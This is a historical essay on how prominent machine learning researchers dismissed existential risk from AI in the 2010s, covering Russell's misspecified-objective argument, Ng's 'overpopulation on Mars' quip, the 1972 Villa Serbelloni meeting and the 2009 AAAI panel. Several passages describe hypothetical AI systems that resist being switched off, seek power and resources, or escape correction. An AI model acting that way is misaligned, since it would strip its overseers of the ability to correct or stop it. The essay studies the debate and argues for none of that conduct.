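# How mainstream machine learning dismissed existential risk from AI in the 2010s

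## What was dismissed, and how a field can come to agree

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The worry is as old as the field, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced versions of it. But in the 2010s, most of the prominent machine learning researchers who discussed it publicly treated it as science fiction or as a problem for a distant century. Some but not all of them changed their minds in the 2020s.

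Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its most successful form, deep learning, uses neural networks with many layers. Deep learning was marginal until about 2012 and dominant soon after. The dismissals of existential risk came during this rapid progress, often from the people responsible for it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Some surveys use a stricter standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It is also the title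 of his 2014 book on the dangers of such an intellect.

### Russell's argument

An exchange on the website Edge produced a compact statement of the case for worry. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) described the fear of intelligent machines as religious thinking in a technical field, a version of the Frankenstein story. Scientists and writers added mostly sceptical comments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied that many of the commenters had answered the weak arguments for concern and ignored the substantial ones.

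Russell's own version starts from the fact that AI researchers try to build machines that make high-quality decisions, where quality means how well the outcome scores on an objective that somebody has given the machine. He saw two difficulties with that, neither of which requires the machine to be conscious or malicious. First, the objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself running and to acquire computing power and physical resources, since these help with almost any task. He added a point familiar from optimisation, that when an objective leaves some variables out, the best-scoring solution often pushes them to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. In his words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," as King Midas did when he wished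 that everything he touched would turn to gold.

In another short essay for Edge, Russell distinguished a machine that is better at making decisions from a machine that makes better decisions. A system told only to maximise the number of paper clips might invent astonishing technology while turning all available matter into paper clips, but its decisions would still be, in his words, "just plain dumb".

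Writing a complete objective is difficult because, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a foolproof specification could require spelling out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. Economists study a related problem in employment, where workers rewarded for the measurable parts of their job may neglect the rest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also draws this parallel.

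*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates the mechanism with a hypothetical system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care equally about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. The system begins with a random or chronological feed, in which diversity and well-being are high. Optimisation at first raises the total of the four goods. The total then levels off and falls, because the system keeps taking attention away from diversity and well-being to gain a little more revenue and engagement quality. If the process settles, both omitted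 goods end up at the lowest level they can reach. Choosing a different pair of goods for the objective only changes which ones suffer.

Nobody dies in this example, and it depends on the designers never revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if people can update the objective at regular intervals, they can end up better off, at least in theory. This is why self-preservation matters so much in Russell's argument. A bad objective is an ordinary engineering fault unless the system prevents people from correcting it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, later expanded this part of the case into an argument with six premises. He wrote cautiously that agents much more intelligent than people would "plausibly" have reasons to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic.

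### Four claims that passed for one

Sceptics attacked this argument at different points. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than thirty objections. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks the sceptics are badly wrong, but his list helps separate four claims that the public tended to hear as a single message from the experts: that AGI is impossible; that it is very far off; that it may come, but work on its risks is useless now; and that it may come, but would not be dangerous.

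Few people said outright that superhuman AI was impossible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell quoted a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which said that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". He complained that the report offered no evidence for this and thought it odd for researchers to defend AI by predicting that the field would never reach its own goal. The claim is hedged, though, and may have been aimed at film robots more than at Bostrom. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued more subtly that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but have gained little from it.

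The claim that the danger was far off was much more common. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known figures in deep learning, made the most famous version of it when he compared the worry to one about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell answered that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also distrusted the forecasts. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy, and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours later. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about how far off something is, but not how often this happens, because people rarely retell the cases in which experts were right.

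Ng also moves from the claim that the problem is distant to the claim that working on it now is futile, and the second claim needs its own support. Yampolskiy reports that safety work is usually considered premature because there is no superintelligent system to run experiments on. He answers that researchers had already published a good deal of such work, but this is a weak reply because the existence of papers does not show that they will help. Russell's asteroid analogy does not settle the matter either, because astronomers know how asteroids move, whereas a researcher in 2015 could reasonably say that nobody knew how an AGI would work.

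The remaining claim was that a very capable AI would be safe, or at least manageable. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker accused those who worried of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Many researchers said that people could simply switch the machine off. Russell answered all of them that a machine could resist being switched off without any such instinct, as long as it had an objective and could foresee that it would fail at that objective once it was off.

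LeCun knew this reply and did not accept it. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that the makers of a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch a coffee would have to be extremely talented yet too careless to include obvious safeguards. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell agreed that the program might understand the trouble perfectly well, but said it would have no reason to avoid it if its objective left it out. His argument is sound for a machine that pursues a fixed objective to the end, which Russell called the "standard model" of AI. The two sides disagreed about whether a very capable machine would be built on that model, and whether engineers would catch a bad objective while they could still change it.

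A person can hold any one of these four views and reject the rest. Yampolskiy notes that people who think superintelligence is impossible will typically grant that it would be dangerous if it existed. LeCun assumes in his argument about drives that capable machines will arrive, while Ng doesn't say in his quip what would happen after they did. The 2016 survey asked researchers separately whether Russell's argument pointed to an important problem and how valuable it was to work on that problem at the time. AI Impacts reported that two thirds called the problem at least moderately important, while only a third thought work on it was at least as valuable as work on other problems in AI.

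### Insiders and outsiders

"Mainstream machine learning" here means people whose standing came from the field: researchers who published at its main conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML; heads of large laboratories, such as LeCun at Facebook; and fellows of its learned societies, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Much of the public argument was among people outside this group. Of the eighteen commenters who responded to Lanier on Edge, only Brooks and Russell had made their careers in AI research; the others included physicists, a geneticist and a magazine publisher. Pinker and Kelly were influential sceptics, but their opinions are not evidence of what machine learning researchers thought.

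Three groups outside the field were worried about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a small nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, was academically respectable, but its staff came largely from outside machine learning. LessWrong was an online forum about reasoning, and the network around it and MIRI became known as the rationalist community. Effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, overlapped with all three and became a main funder of work on AI risk.

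Russell belonged to the mainstream, yet he credited his argument to outsiders, naming Bostrom and the researcher Steve Omohundro. The outsiders welcomed his support. FHI reprinted his Edge comment as a description of its own position, and MIRI (2014) pointed its readers to the same conversation as a discussion of Bostrom's book. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he drafted an open letter in January 2015 calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and was the first to sign it. A researcher could thus read much the same argument from a textbook author or on an internet forum, and might respond quite differently to each. Stigma by association means losing standing because one shares a concern with a group held in low regard, whatever one's own reasons for the concern.

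Yampolskiy questions whether insiders deserved special deference. Knowing everything about cement, he says, does not make someone an expert on where to put the emergency exits. But the claim that dangerous AI was far off was about the technology itself, and the people who built the systems had knowledge of it that most outsiders lacked.

### Ways of arriving at the same opinion

When most of a profession says the same thing, the obvious explanation is that its members weighed the evidence independently and reached the same conclusion. Someone who spent 2014 training a neural network to label photographs saw every day how much it could not do. Thousands of people with that experience might all conclude that AGI was remote without consulting anybody. Their agreement would then be real evidence, though weaker than their numbers suggest if they had all drawn on the same narrow experience.

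Agreement can also come from copying. In an information cascade, people one after another set aside their own evidence or impressions, which economists call private signals, because they infer more from what earlier people said. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, stress that this is not irrational. A doctoral student who has never read Bostrom and hears three famous professors dismiss the subject can sensibly assume that they have looked into it. But if the professors made the same assumption about one another, a large consensus may rest on very little examination. People with plenty of information of their own may not be swayed, and a cascade may be confined to one group while society at large believes something else.

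Reputational herding looks the same from outside, but the motive differs. People voice the common view, whatever they believe, because dissent would damage their reputation. Kuran and Sunstein call the resulting chain reaction a reputational cascade, and observe that it can remove dissenting opinions from public discussion entirely. It can also produce pluralistic ignorance, where many people privately doubt a view but each wrongly thinks the others hold it. People need not lie much for this to happen, because silence can also mislead. AI researchers did misread one another about timing. In the 2016 survey, their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence varied widely, yet more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date. This does not show that anyone was hiding a fear of extinction.

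Motivated belief changes what a person sincerely thinks. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that AI might be unsafe, and he quotes Upton Sinclair's remark about the man whose salary depends on his not understanding something. Pride can also bias belief. Russell suspected his colleagues of "tribalism", an instinct to unite in defence of AI when it seemed to be under attack, though this was a guess and he had not measured it. An anonymous questionnaire can reveal the doubts that researchers conceal in reputational herding, but it can't reveal motivated belief in the same way, because researchers whose interests have already shaped their beliefs have no concealed doubt to admit.

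Real cases mix these motives. The field had lived through AI winters, periods in which funding and interest collapsed after AI failed to meet inflated promises, so researchers had reason to dislike talk that might bring on another. Yampolskiy reports that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI prompted senior researchers to get in touch because they feared for the field's development and funding. His account doesn't show whether they thought the paper was wrong, harmful to the field, or both.

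The same explanations apply to the people who raised the alarm, who also had organisations to fund and social reasons to agree with their friends. Kuran and Sunstein wrote mainly about scares, in which vivid stories and social pressure persuaded the public that minor hazards were grave. A sceptic in the 2010s could easily have described the fear of superintelligence the same way.

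## Before 2014: failed promises and the low standing of talk about general AI

Warnings that machines might take over came from inside computing before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In the early 1950s Alan Turing predicted that if people built machines that could think, the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reprints the passage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published a paper on the moral and technical consequences of automation. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a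 machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

Good also predicted when the intelligence explosion would happen. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, found that in 1962 Good expected it in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine back to about 1994, give or take ten years. His argument doesn't depend on these dates, but anyone who read it in 2005 could see that his forecasts had failed.

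### The promises

Two founders of AI made predictions similar to Good's. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

Some of the best-known examples are less damning than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected, in the same passage, that people would keep an economic advantage in many kinds of work. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the journalist who wrote the article also got Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American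 computer scientists gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42% thought it would take longer.

The disappointments were still real. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Three years later Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, funding for neural-network research then dwindled to almost nothing. In Britain a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI at all but two universities. Historians disagree about when the first AI winter began, and one counts 1975 to 1985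 as boom years. But Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the AI methods of the day, which Muehlhauser judges largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did. So the field had already once paid too little attention to a critic without technical credentials, although Dreyfus thought that AI would fail.

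### Villa Serbelloni, 1972

In June 1972, ten men, nearly all of them from machine intelligence research, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, organised the meeting with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, held that it was "too early to speculate". At the end, the group signed a statement acknowledging that computing had increasingly important social consequences, but proposed no action, on the grounds that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

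Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, calls it disingenuous to claim that it was too early. Her simplest evidence is that the group speculated freely. Michie handed out a questionnaire on when machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". An outline of the discussion by another participant, Cordell Green, covered the loss of control over systems too complex to understand, automated networks that ran cities with no regard for human values, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

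Powell also thinks that money was a motive. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting entirely about threats, with a title that mentioned the "social responsibility" of the researcher. Lighthill was then brought in to assess British AI, and by the time Michie settled the final agenda, he knew that Lighthill's report would move funding away from his own work. By then the title said "implications" instead of "responsibility", and Green's account of the meeting covered benefits, such as computer aids for artists, as well as risks.

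This part of her case rests mostly on timing, and Powell says only that Lighthill's report "might have" influenced Michie's priorities. It also explains Michie better than McCarthy, who wanted to wait because he was optimistic that AI itself would help people foresee the consequences of different policies. Michie's funding was in the most obvious danger, yet he was the most persistent of the group. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications and tried to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976. Lord Balfour, a banker and the only panel member from outside the field, told him that the others showed "rather little support". Fear for funding may have softened what the group said in 1972, but it doesn't explain their lack of interest afterwards. They may have thought, as Powell allows, that it was too soon to act.

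### Learning not to promise

AI recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One, which configured orders for new computers, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Few people still talked about human-level machines. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI, or something like it, turned up only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz.

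Senior researchers worried about another collapse even while money was coming in. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was scarce, and he feared this would happen again. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984. The panel's moderator, Drew McDermott, wanted the field to prevent one by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". He had written in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore "on the border of crackpottery".

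People who had lived through this had reason to keep the words "general" and "human-level" out of a grant application. It is hard to establish how often funders rejected applications for using them. There is clearer evidence that research topics changed. Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist who wrote a history of the field, said that research moved in the 1970s from general problem-solvers to expert programs, partly because general intelligence had proved so difficult.

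Yann LeCun drew the same lesson for deep learning. In IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, he warned that comparing the technique to the brain gave it an aura of magic and led to hype. AI had gone through several winters, he said, "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver." He said researchers had to be optimistic without overselling, and honest with their funders as well as themselves. He was already criticizing hype months before Nick Bostrom's book came out. In KDnuggets' *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (2014), he made fun of the fashion for "big data", comparing it to teenage sex because everyone talked about it and nobody really knew how to do it.

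Researchers could agree with LeCun without copying him, because students of AI learned about the failed forecasts from the same textbooks and older colleagues. Most people who know that confident predictions of human-level AI have failed for fifty years will discount the next one, even if they never discuss it with one another. The researchers' agreement therefore doesn't show that an information cascade took place, though it all rests on one historical record.

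That record gave researchers good reason to distrust anyone who named a year for AGI, but they couldn't infer from it whether AGI would be safe when it came. Some of the record had also spread by repetition, like the promise that Minsky denied making.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. Part of its job was to respond to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines. AAAI lists 25 members, including Waltz, Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who later made the quip about Mars. Neither LeCun nor Geoffrey Hinton, the other leading champion of neural networks, was a member.

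Nineteen of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), drew only a limited comparison between the two meetings. The biologists had faced a sudden advance and had recently put a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its scientists openly called "somewhat disappointing". Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts excited by things like Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The "singularity" is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that human life changes beyond recognition.

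Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems, though the panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems to minimise surprises. The group that dealt with these questions recommended telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. This reassurance was odd, because some panel members still wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The chairs also expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. Apart from the remark about slow progress, Horvitz and Selman said little about why scientists felt comfortable.

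The chairs were summarising months of discussion, and such a summary can make a group sound more united than it is. David McAllester, a machine learning researcher in Chicago, had chaired the group on the pace and control of AI. Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who knew him, described his views that summer in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester thought that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. He thought the decisive step would be an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improved itself and then repeated the process. He was trying his hardest to bring one about, and when someone later emailed him about the report, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally didn't think a chain reaction in the next few decades should be dismissed.

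McAllester also told a newspaper that the singularity would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his own blog, in a passage reprinted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he wrote that "most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence." He thought it more rational to admit that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and quoted McCarthy's estimate of between five and five hundred years. He therefore thought it prudent to consider how to make AI friendly, though he expected early AGI to be safe and useful for experiments. Failed forecasts had persuaded his colleagues that AGI was remote, but the same failures could equally support his view that nobody knew when it would arrive.

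His remark about academics is one man's impression, but Fortnow's post contains an example of what he meant. Fortnow disagreed with him completely and wrote that people think in ways computers never can, so "we'll never see a Singularity". One reader compared this to the belief of nineteenth-century chemists that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Horvitz was less dismissive than the report he had signed. When an interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, but that he had mixed feelings.

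The interim report appeared again as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), in a book called *Singularity Hypotheses*. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the idea of the singularity, added a reply. He wasn't especially alarmed either, and wrote that more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons". In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced AI100, a longer-lived Stanford study, to the panel's work. AI100's dismissal of superhuman robots later annoyed Russell.

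### The LessWrong interviews

Researchers had dismissed the subject mostly in passing, and few people had asked them detailed questions about it. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a self-described transhumanist and sceptic, began emailing such questions to experts. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) records that he kept publishing their answers until 2013. He told the experts that he was not a journalist and was writing for LessWrong, a forum that few of them had reason to regard as an authority. He asked for the years by which they gave human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being developed, and for the probability that an AI able to modify itself would cause human extinction within a century.

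*Interview series on risks from AI* includes well-known AI researchers such as Nilsson, Michael Littman, Jürgen Schmidhuber and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, as well as a historian and a mathematician who won the Fields Medal. Kruel asked everyone more or less the same questions within a short period, so Muehlhauser found it tempting to treat the series as a survey. But he warned that the larger collection of forecasts containing these answers might be heavily biased, partly because most of the forecasts were easy to find. Vincent Müller and Bostrom soon put similar questions to larger groups.

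The people Kruel interviewed disagreed. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a summary by the Icelandic research institute IIIM, presented John Laird's and Kristinn Thórisson's answers as reassurance that AI's potential had limits. Schmidhuber, by contrast, argued in *Singularity Hypotheses* that an intelligence explosion would come within a few decades if trends continued. Legg said in another interview that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, and that its risks would then start to matter in practice.

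Abram Demski, a doctoral student who hoped to build general AI, gave one of the more detailed answers. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2027 at 50%, yet thought researchers were already about as aware of the risks as they should be. To estimate the chance that a badly made AI would cause extinction, he multiplied rough probabilities for five conditions. The system would have to have long-term goals of its own (0.1), lack socialisation (0.1), have access to spare computing power on the internet (0.9), pursue a goal that was very bad for people (0.5) and face no equally capable rivals (0.1). The product is 0.00045, which he raised to about one in a thousand to allow for other possibilities. But he didn't entirely trust his method, and wondered whether he had found so many reasons for a low number because he had been looking for them.

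## 2014 and 2015: famous people raise the alarm and researchers answer

In the spring of 2014, while *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas, Stephen Hawking wrote a short article with Stuart Russell and two physicists at MIT, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In the article, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, they warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that no law of physics rules out an arrangement of particles that computes better than a brain. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would tell them to call when they got here, but the four thought people were treating AI in roughly this way. They saw little serious research on the problem outside a few nonprofits, including MIRI and FHI.

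Only Hawking's name was in the headline. Readers could easily miss that one of his co-authors had written the standard textbook on AI.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer and became a bestseller. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, described the book as an attempt to impose the rigour of analytic philosophy on ideas from the margins of academic thought. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, promoted the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended it too. Academic journals were slower. *Futures* received Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), in September 2014 but did not put it online until the following August, when Bostrom's argument had been in the newspapers for a year.

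On 24 October 2014, an audience member at MIT asked Musk about AI. He guessed that it was humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. People remembered another line, quoted in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER): "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He compared AI's makers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. Many of the researchers who spoke to the press over the next year were answering Musk, although Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives involves nothing like a demon.

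In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation that Tegmark had helped found, held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The meeting led to the open letter that Russell had drafted. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it. They included Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and all three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought a year earlier. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, also signed. Researchers applied for grants from a $10 million gift, which Musk announced on 15 January, according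 to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

The letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and people could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. The accompanying list of research questions included legal and ethical ones about autonomous weapons. We therefore can't tell from the signatures how many of these people feared extinction, but senior researchers were willing to put their names publicly alongside Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. AAAI's *AI Magazine* later printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a letter to the editor.

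### "Genuine A.I. researchers"

At the end of January Gates told Reddit users that he, too, was concerned about superintelligence. The journalist Erik Sofge replied within days in Popular Science, with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He had already asked several researchers about superintelligence: Yann LeCun; Yoshua Bengio, who led a deep learning lab in Montreal; and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the start-up Vicarious. Sofge said he had chosen them for their work in machine learning, not for their opinions. He asked how anyone could build a prison for a demon when demons aren't real, and concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers", the people who struggle to make systems work at all, did not expect superintelligence to take them by surprise.

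More articles of this kind followed, including Sherman's (2015) *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* in *Fortune* in March. In May, Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that, as far as he knew, none of Musk, Hawking and Gates was an AI researcher. He quoted four people who were. One of them, LeCun, said that most of those asking what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards were "not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists".

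LeCun knew more than Hawking about how close anyone was to building AGI. But Sofge and Naam also suggested that people with such knowledge were not worried, and by January 2015 this was at least an exaggeration, since Russell was an expert and was worried. Sofge reported that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence, but both of its founders had signed the FLI letter earlier that month. A small company can support research that it has no intention of doing itself, so readers could infer little from the news that a firm had no safety programme.

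The sceptical articles also drew on fewer researchers than the number of articles suggests, so someone who read four of them might have heard from the same few men each time. Naam took his LeCun quotation from Sofge's interview and his Ng quotation from another article, and Khatchadourian repeated Ng's best line later that year.

Some researchers worried about the alarm itself. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio said that people in his field were concerned about "fear-mongering", which might confuse the public and put off investors and students. He also feared that someone who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers. The magazine concluded that the AI community's most urgent task was to fix its branding. Bengio's remarks show that researchers had practical reasons to want the discussion to end, but he was open about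 these reasons, and they are not evidence that he privately thought the danger was real.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had founded Google's deep learning project, Google Brain, and was by this time chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015, he told Fusion, a news site that later became Splinter, for its article *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in a few hundred years people might have colonised Mars and pollution might be killing them, which would make the problem pressing, but that it wasn't productive to work on it yet.

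Other people changed the remark as they repeated it. The phrase "killer robots" came from Fusion's headline, while Ng talked in the interview about AI turning evil. Khatchadourian attributed the line only to a "leading researcher" and wrote that he didn't *worry* about the danger, whereas Ng had told Fusion that he didn't *work* on it. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015), the comparison is about worrying over "general AI". Krakovna was reporting on a symposium that December, at which Ng spoke of overcrowding on the star system Alpha Centauri instead of Mars.

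The change from "work" to "worry" matters because a person can decline to work on a problem and still want someone else to. Ng took this position at the symposium, saying that long-term safety research was not his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it. Krakovna belonged to FLI and had helped organise the event, so she had reason to welcome the concession, though she also reported his jokes.

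Ng's reasoning was more careful than the joke. He said he could see no realistic path from the systems he was building to anything that would turn evil. His main evidence was machine translation. He said the best English-to-Chinese systems had "read" almost all the text that existed in both languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas.

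That was a fair observation about how much data the systems of 2015 needed, but it supports the conclusion only if a machine has to learn as efficiently as a person to do what a person does. A less efficient machine might still manage it if data and computing power became cheap enough. The interviewer had just asked Ng to suppose that computers would keep getting faster, and to say whether he foresaw sentient AI in forty years. Ng talked about algorithms, and the interviewer told his readers that this was not an answer. Ng also said that most people he talked to did not think they were on the path to sentient AI, but Russell's argument does not depend on sentience.

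Ng told Fusion that some AI might turn evil in "maybe hundreds of years", or maybe thousands, but that he didn't know. At NIPS he argued that even superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, could predict nothing five years ahead, so longer forecasts were useless. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knows nothing about what lies beyond five years can't rule out general AI in twenty. He was right, and his point also weakens the original joking comparison with Mars, which works only if the speaker knows that the problem is remote.

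The comparison with overpopulation on Mars also assumes that the danger would build gradually and in plain sight. Settlers would arrive first, the population would grow for generations, and everyone would see the crowding get worse. Bostrom feared that AI would give no such warning. He imagined researchers working for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot. Because the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical, he argued, the step from one to the other might be very short, and nobody would be alarmed until just before it. This is a thought experiment, and the steps could turn out to be uneven in some other way. But anyone who wants to wait until the danger is visible has to assume that there will be a warning.

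Russell's favourite reply to the argument from distance was the story of Ernest Rutherford and Leo Szilard, which he told to other AI researchers as a warning. In Khatchadourian's longer version, Rutherford had helped to show that atoms store enormous amounts of energy. In 1933 he said that anyone who expected to draw power from them was "talking moonshine". Szilard read this in the papers the next day, went for an irritated walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When he went to see Rutherford about it, Rutherford threw him out. About a decade later physicists used the idea to build the atomic bomb. Russell concluded that AI still needed breakthroughs, but that they can happen overnight.

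The story is true, and Russell chose it because it makes his point. Khatchadourian warned that the history of science is an uneven guide here, and an opponent could cite Herbert Simon's failed forecast about chess. The ending also helps Russell less than the beginning, since the idea came in a day but the weapon took about ten years. People disagreed about whether that would be long enough to make AGI safe.

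Khatchadourian also gives an example from machine learning. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine, and that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network only associated words with objects and didn't understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he had been wrong. This too is a single case that a journalist selected, but it comes from the field and period in question, and Poggio was judging a task far narrower than general intelligence.

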